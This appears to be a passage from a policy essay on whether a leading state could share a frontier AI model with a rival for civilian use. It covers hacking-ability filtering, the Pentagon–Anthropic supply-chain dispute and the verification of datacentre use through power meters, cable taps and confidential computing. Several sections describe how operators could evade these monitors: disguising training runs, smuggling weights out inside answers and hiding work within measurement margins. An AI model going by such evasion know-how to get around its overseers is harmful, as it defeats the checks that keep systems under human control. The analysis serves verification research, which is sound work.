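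Moonshot's reason for the cuts suggests a more modest use of filtering than making a model harmless. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would raise the best available hacking ability. Attackers can already download V4.1-Flash for free, and it scored higher on the same test, so on that measure the release of K3.1 Pro doesn't add to the hacking ability available to them.

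A leader sharing with a rival could adopt the same target. If it cut its model's hacking ability to the level of the rival's best domestic model, L for that use (the time the rival's laboratories would need to catch up) would be close to zero, while the model could remain months ahead in medicine. This would be much easier to achieve by filtering than removing the ability altogether. But it works only if the cut survives fine-tuning. The rival's engineers would be adding a specialised skill to a model that already programs very well, and they have plenty of their own hacking exercises to train it on. If they could restore the ability in three weeks, the cut would reduce a five-month head start by only three weeks. Moonshot has not published a test of how long that would take with Kimi.

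### Handing over the results

The leader could avoid these problems by keeping the model and sharing its results. Suppose the rival's health ministry asks for a drug against a resistant infection. Scientists in the leader's country run the model and send back ten promising compounds with the evidence for each. The rival's laboratories test them and, if one works, its factories make it. The rival never receives a model that its army could use to search a power company's network.

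Some research suits this arrangement very well. In 2022 Google DeepMind published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists could look up the one they needed without running the model. This worked because the questions were known in advance and one set of answers served everyone. Much of medicine is different, because a doctor who needs to know tonight whether two drugs will react badly in one patient can't wait for the next batch of results.

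The rival's scientists would also learn less from receiving an answer than from working with the model, and would have to send another request to follow up a surprising result. They would have to show the leader their data and explain what they were trying to do, which companies with valuable drugs in development would resist. The leader would also choose which requests to serve first.

Results can still help an army indirectly by freeing domestic researchers for military work, as German dyes would have freed Swedish researchers. Some results, such as a way to break a cipher, have direct military uses. Others might have a second use, as when a new alloy for hospital implants also suits an engine. The leader would have to sort results by subject, but its scientists would at least see each one before it was released.

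Sharing a narrow model is a middle option between sharing a list of results and sharing a general model. The leader could itself use distillation to make one, training a small model on its large model's answers about chest scans, and give the small model to the hospitals. An army might adapt that model to look for missile launchers, but it could start just as well from an image model that anyone can download, so the hospital model would give it almost no advantage. Some narrow models could still be harmful, since a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous would be useful for making poisons as well as avoiding them. A small model for reading scans also could not plan an experiment or combine evidence from several fields, which are the main reasons for wanting a frontier model.

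### A government that refused the limits

In the cases so far, the recipient tries to get around the supplier's limits. In 2026 the American government openly rejected an American supplier's limits, then treated the supplier's influence over its own product as a threat. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts this history, drawing on the appeals court's opinion.

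Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term |
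| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that Claude presents a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California sets aside one designation of Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds another by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

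The Pentagon's case rested on what Anthropic might do later. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the company's refusal of the new term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he thought raised the possibility that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

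Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" for Claude. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it without attaching a label that threatened the company's other business. This is a strong objection to the severity of the Pentagon's response but a weaker answer to its worry about the supplier's influence, since a customer that stops buying for that reason has judged the risk much as the Pentagon did.

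The appeals court sided with the Pentagon. The law it applied, from 2018, covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that a bad motive isn't required because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter either, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training each new version, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". So a supplier with no access to the copy a customer is running still influences the customer through the next version.

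Judge Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", Henderson thought the word meant deliberate, deceptive interference, which did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. On the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar argument in its petition, claiming that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

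The California judge had ruled very differently in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The judge saw no credible threat behind the designation, only retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's negotiating position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

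Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The appeals court said that it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the other law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. But the courts disagree about the government's motives. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

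If the California judge is right about the motive, the Pentagon may have been using security as an excuse, and the dispute is weaker evidence that a government will always find a supplier's influence intolerable. But the demand for "any lawful use" came first, and Hegseth had aimed it at AI contracts in general. The Pentagon could also refuse more easily because other leading American companies were ready to sell to it. A state whose only alternative was much worse might have accepted the two prohibitions.

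Even so, a government objected to two narrow limits set by a company in its own country and subject to its own courts. A rival's defence ministry would face much broader limits, set by a company that answers to a foreign government, so it would probably be less willing to build anything important on the shared model. The leader wants that reluctance in the defence ministry, but the rival's health ministry may be reluctant for the same reasons.

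### Dependence on the supplier

Under the earlier condition, that p × D must be greater than g, the rival is more likely to keep its promise when D, its loss from being cut off, is large. If its hospitals depend heavily on the shared model, the rival has good reason to keep its army from using it. But the dependence that reassures the leader would also hurt the hospitals if the leader cut them off for an unrelated reason, such as a quarrel over tariffs or an election.

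Suppose the chance of an unrelated cut-off is q, and the model is worth B to the rival for as long as access lasts. The rival should accept hosted access only if B is greater than q × D. Together the two conditions put D between a floor and a ceiling:

g / p < D < B / q

With invented values of 4 for g and 10 for B, and with p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, a deal is possible at any level of dependence (D) from 8 to 50. If the leader's chance of discovering military use (p) is only 5 percent, the minimum rises to 80. That is above the maximum of 50, so no level of dependence satisfies both sides, and the rival would either cheat or stay away.

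China's own models trail American ones by about seven months, so a Chinese hospital that lost access to an American model could switch to a somewhat weaker domestic one. The switch might be expensive and unpleasant, but it would hardly be a disaster. D is therefore small for China, perhaps too small to deter an army with a valuable use in mind. A country without its own models would have a much larger D and could more easily make a believable promise, but a leader seldom fears such a country. A recipient can also lower D by keeping a domestic model ready, as any prudent health ministry would.

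The June order gave foreign customers some evidence about q. They lost access to two models for 18 days because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who thought the move would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

The order was also hard to foresee. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that American officials had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the supplier transferred no technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The June order treated such access as an export anyway, partly because of the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.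 But it applied to foreigners everywhere, and a customer with staff in Canada sued. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees until a second letter exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreign customers could keep using a restricted model that stayed on the supplier's computers. Beijing may be exempting hosted access because the supplier can still monitor and withdraw it, or because Chinese companies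 earn money from it. The draft would do little about models already in circulation, since it exempts technology that open-source releases have made public.

American politicians worry about dependence when Americans are the customers. The House committees compare Chinese open-weight models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually had to spend $5 billion replacing. They note that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so the committees' fear is partly about losing access to the next version, which is similar to the appeals court's point about amber.

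That gives the supplier real control over a company that needs the best model every year, but much less over an army with a single urgent use, because the weights the army already has may be good enough. The leader could calm a rival's hospitals' fear of a cut-off by offering them weights instead of hosted access, but it would then lose sight of how the army uses the model. With hosted access, it could try to lower q by agreeing in advance on the only grounds for a cut-off without long notice. The June order shows that a company's assurance would mean little without its government's agreement. Raising p would help both sides, because a smaller threat would then keep the army out and give the hospitals less to fear.

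## Whether rivals could verify civilian-only use

The leader's chance of catching military use depends partly on the technology. An observer can tell a battleship from a ferry by sight, but an AI model can run on the same kind of chip, in the same kind of building, whether it serves civilian or military users.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute much of the record of arms control to two properties of the technologies that states tried to limit. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much inspectors need to see. It is low when the military and civilian versions look alike, are made in the same factories, are kept in similar places and can change roles quickly. Integration is how widely a technology is used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy, and it determines how much else inspectors will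 learn. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones will also see trade secrets and information that would help target the factory in a war.

### Where arms control has worked

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform. Five changed so much over time that they count twice, making 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Episodes | What states managed |
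|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Agreements, such as those on long-range missiles from the 1970s |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Agreements with intrusive inspection on nuclear and chemical technology; none on hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Mostly agreements that relied on spying or on tightly limited inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
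| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no means of verification |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleship tonnage without inspectors, because large guns and heavy armour were visible from outside. Nuclear technology requires inspectors, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States let them in because a tour of a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not raise concerns about military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

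A technology can also become easier to monitor. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets had moved their missiles into underground silos and were building larger rockets for space, and American intelligence could tell the two apart from a distance. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

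Civilian-only use was hard to verify for spacecraft, because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that opening space systems to inspectors could create "an unacceptable risk".

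Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" contains widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Three of the five (satellites, drones and biotechnology) started in an easier category and moved into the dead zone as their uses multiplied, which is a bad sign for AI.

They did both the classifying and the grading themselves, and judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory. The dead zone rests on only five episodes, and for one of these, motor vehicles, they list no talks, not even failed ones. The satellite negotiations are better evidence, because officials on both sides raised the verification problem at the time and kept running into it.

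Vaynman and Volpe forecast "insurmountable" challenges for AI. They expect any sign of military purpose to lie deep in a system's code, which states would refuse to open to inspection because related systems run throughout their armies and companies. But AI was not one of the 24 technologies. They left out things that improve weapons without being weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI as a similar enabling technology. They expected most of the omitted technologies to be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they knew of no agreement limiting them. But they concede that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements doesn't prove that verification was the obstacle.

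They suggest that states instead agree on behaviour, which others can observe, and accept that any response will come after the damage. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That agreement is of this type, as is the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how that will work. Some behaviour is also hard to observe. A satellite can show that a missile was launched, but not whether a person made the decision.

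### From computing power to the battlefield

How easily rivals can tell civilian from military use may vary over the life of a single model. Hickey, writing from OpenAI in 2024, looked for a distinction at four points: the model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build around it and how they deploy those systems.

The inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power. Military and civilian models can start from the same general training data. The smaller set of data used for fine-tuning is more revealing, since sonar recordings, for example, suggest naval use, but fine-tuning takes few resources and a state can do it late. Algorithms are the least promising input to monitor, because companies guard them and a finished model fits in a fairly small file. Computing power is the easiest to observe. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most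 advanced chips, and a large training run uses enough electricity and water, and gives off enough heat, to be noticed from outside.

Even so, Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as only low to medium. An outsider would have to find out how much of it a state has, whether the state uses it for general-purpose models, whether it is training or running them, and for whom. There is less evidence to answer each successive question, and the same data centre could run climate simulations for one ministry and simulations of a military campaign for another.

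The generality that makes a model easy to convert to military use also makes its capabilities even harder for rivals to assess. A state can signal a narrow purpose by adopting a narrow system. By Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to deploy the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea because it would have been little use against Russian missiles. A state that adopted a general model could not reassure others this way, because a model that could predict the path of a medium-range missile might also be able to predict that of a long-range one. Similarly, a health ministry cannot point to a general model as evidence that it wants the model only for medicine.

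Military use is easier to detect once somebody connects the model to equipment. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable, because a missile launcher has few civilian uses, and software as moderately so. He therefore thinks limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on models. Platform limits would help with drones and air defence, but not with hacking or intelligence analysis, which need no special equipment and are also the military uses a model can be converted to most quickly.

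At the last stage, deployment, verification depends largely on whether armies and companies use different models. In 2024 Hickey judged that civilian progress in AI was still contributing little to military capability. The Pentagon's same-day access to a new Google model and the reported use of Claude in the war with Iran suggest that this has changed. When soldiers and office workers use the same model through similar software, rivals can't tell military from civilian use by how the model is deployed.

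Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after the treaty that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, under which each state would test the other's models. The leading state could use these tests to learn how far behind the rival's own laboratories were, and so how much sharing a model would advance them. The tests would reveal much less about who was using the models.

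### What inspectors could measure

Unlike the missile negotiators, the leader in a sharing deal supplies the model, so it can insist on particular chips, buildings and software before handing anything over. Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor such a site, though mainly to enforce limits on AI development rather than to keep a shared model in civilian use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey and draws on 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would have to confirm that the operator has described its declared work accurately, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones. Six sources of evidence could help: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The last three already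 exist, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An operator determined to cheat could probably still evade the technical methods.

The simplest measure is to monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, suggests that both sides do this at the gates, as the START treaty on nuclear missiles provided for at certain sites. The report rates this as feasible within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would see chips or disks leaving, but they would also see how the site protects itself, which the host country's security service would prefer to keep private.

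Power meters reveal more about what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in sync, and the building's power use rises and falls with each training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data with at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that an operator had declared as ordinary question-answering, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

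Of the eight ways tested to hide the training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with one false alarm per thousand runs. In small trials, a model trained this way also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same quality.

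These results come from simulations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from a real Nvidia H200, including training hidden inside declared question-answering, but a laboratory set-up is still very different from a data centre whose owner wants to deceive the inspectors. A meter is attractive because it exposes very little about the data being processed, such as the contents of a patient's file, but for the same reason it can't show inspectors whose file it is.

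A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make training difficult as well as detect it. Its inspecting body could restrict the connections between chips so that they could still run models but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. In a sharing deal, this might stop an army from doing large-scale fine-tuning on the shared chips, but it would not stop an army from using the model as supplied.

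Cryptographic checks are the most direct answer to Vaynman and Volpe, because they are meant to prove something to inspectors without revealing anything else. Confidential computing, for example, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which can also issue a signed statement identifying the software it is running. It is already sold commercially, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft version that lets outsiders check which model and which standing instructions the operator has approved. Such services are meant to hide the model's weights from the computers' owner and the users' questions from the model's owner, which is very close to what the leader and its rival would each want.

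Unlike most companies that rent servers, however, a rival state has a laboratory for taking chips apart. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could give inspectors the clearest view of all, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side doesn't trust. The rival would suspect a backdoor in chips from an American company, as the leader would in chips from a Chinese one.

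In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that aims to stop a data centre's operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, without relying on a trusted chip. A tap on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it, and the operator would send that data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the auditor. Nobody has built the device yet, but the researchers expect that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in only a few months.

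*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a cheaper method, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers late, the auditor learns only that it may be busy with something else. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips idle but is secretly using 100 of them. An auditor who sends puzzles to 300 chips has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 100. If the operator is using only ten, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Puzzles also don't help the auditor check chips that the operator has declared busy, and the chips serving the hospitals would be busy all day.

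Belfield's larger plan follows the nuclear model. An international agency would promote peaceful uses of AI and inspect data centres, and only states that passed its inspections could import advanced chips. Belfield thinks the chip trade is easier to control than the nuclear one, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods. Inspectors could count chips and check for tampering. But while nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to tell if some is missing, computing leaves no material to weigh afterwards. No such agency exists, and Belfield expects the plan to take years or decades.

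The two states could also run the building together, or the leader could run it alone. Supplier-run access is already available, but its risks to privacy and continuity would worry the rival's hospitals. If the states ran the building jointly, both would have staff on site who could notice an unfamiliar team or a locked room, but each side's engineers would also work next to the other's equipment every day. Belfield proposes a joint project for the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

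Most of the verification methods are unfinished. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 review by David, a non-specialist in Somerville, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. It also concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese, American and British researchers, write more diplomatically in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They also stress that governments have to turn their aims into concrete claims that someone can check.

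That advice shows that Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism may be out of date for data centres but still holds for how people use a model's answers. If the cryptographic tools work, inspectors will be able to check a data centre without learning much else about it, and AI will be more like nuclear technology, which states do inspect. Inspectors can check that the weights have not left the building and that the chips run only the approved model, but it is much harder to check that nobody used the answers for military purposes, because the users may be hundreds of miles from any of the sensors.

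### One data centre and 200 hospitals

Suppose the leader installs its model in a data centre on the rival's territory to serve 200 hospitals. The centre has 2,000 chips and answers a million questions a day. The answers are all text and total about 4 gigabytes a day, while the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. These numbers are invented. Both sides watch the gates, and we make the generous assumption that every method described above works as its designers hope.

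| Diversion | What the monitors would record | Would the leader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff carry out a disk with the weights on it | A disk at the gate | Probably |
| Staff send the weights out over the network in a day | 500 times the normal traffic | Yes |
| The army extracts the weights from a stolen chip | A missing or damaged chip | Probably, but too late |
| The army fine-tunes the model on sonar recordings | Unapproved software and a training rhythm | Probably |
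| The army runs its own questions on 100 chips | 5 percent more computing than the operator declared | Only with accurate accounting |
| An officer asks a question that a civilian might ask | One more question from a hospital | No |
| The health ministry's old computers go to the army | Nothing, because it happens elsewhere | No |

A thief might try to smuggle the weights out slowly by hiding them in ordinary answers. If the hidden data made up 5 percent of the traffic, this would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The leader has a reason to limit the service to text, because a thief could hide far more data if the centre also sent out large medical images.

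The stolen chip is the worst case in the table. A few chips working together may hold the whole model, and the army needs to obtain the weights only once. The leader would know and could end the deal, but could not get the weights back.

Large amounts of unexplained computing are easy to detect. But if the meters can measure the centre's work only to within 5 percent, 100 of the 2,000 chips could do something else unnoticed. At the centre's normal rate, those chips could answer 50,000 questions a day, enough to translate a great many intercepted messages. Hacking might need even less computing. If an hour on one chip costs $3, the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to beat Zero Energy would pay for 56 chip-hours, or about 0.1 percent of what this centre does in a day. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they say that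 smaller jobs could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. They think that network taps and features built into chips might catch such jobs, if these tools can be made to work.

Even perfect accounting of a model's use would not always distinguish military from civilian use. An officer at a military hospital might ask the model how to distribute blood plasma among six towns when two bridges are closed, and a civilian planner might ask exactly the same question after a flood. The officer's question would come from an approved account, and the approved model would give an answer of normal length. An inspector who read the whole exchange would still not know whether flooding or fighting had closed the bridges. To find out, the inspector would need to see the army's plans, which no army would allow.

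The leader could add a medicine-only filter and use confidential computing to prove that every question passes through it, but the filter would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one question in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the army asked 20 improper questions a day and the filter caught half of them, someone would have to read about 1,010 flagged questions to find the 10 improper ones. Nearly all the rest would come from doctors asking about their patients. If inspectors from the leader's country did the reading, they would see about a thousand of the rival's medical queries a day. Cryptography therefore only partly relieves the conflict between detection and disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

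The leader might decide to tolerate the officer's questions about distributing plasma. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes from the history of nuclear verification that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. Arms inspectors have generally looked for violations large enough to matter in a war, and a better plan for distributing plasma isn't one. With AI, however, the size of a violation doesn't show how much it matters. One question about a flaw in the software that runs a power station could matter more than a year of questions about plasma, yet take up no more room in the records than any one of them.

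Panda also warns that definitions are tedious but critical, and military hospitals are a good example. Treating wounded soldiers is medicine, but it also returns them to the army. The two governments would have to agree before the first day whether military hospitals were among the 200, because they could not use a meter to decide this.

### Safety research that rivals could share

A leader that decided against sharing its model could still work with its rival on making AI safer, but this has its own risks. Joint research might make everyone's models more capable, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess four areas of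 research for these risks and find that two of them, verification and shared protocols, are less risky.

Research on verification scores well because it mostly confirms claims that one side has already made. A method for proving how much computing went into a model doesn't make the model better. The main danger is that a rival helping to design a verification tool will leave a flaw in it, then use that flaw to cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also warn that people who visit each other's data centres to test equipment will learn about the hardware and its weaknesses, so this research creates a smaller version of the disclosure problem it is meant to solve.

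Shared protocols are written rules and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights from theft. The participants write down what they all already know, so the rival gains few new abilities, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems. The risk is more political, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

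Bucknall and colleagues see risks in testing what models can do. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and their methods can make other models more capable. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A joint test of hacking skill might also require each side to reveal how its networks work. Testing for bias, or for how well a model handles different languages, would reveal much less.

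Shared infrastructure is the other riskier area, particularly a jointly owned cluster of chips for safety research, because the same chips can also train dangerous models. Since both sides would use the cluster, each would be more likely to notice what the other was doing on it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that such a cluster could also test methods for verifying how people use computing power. The two states could then find out whether the taps and meters work while the cluster holds only models that both already have. A fault discovered there would do much less harm than one discovered in a data centre holding the leader's best model.
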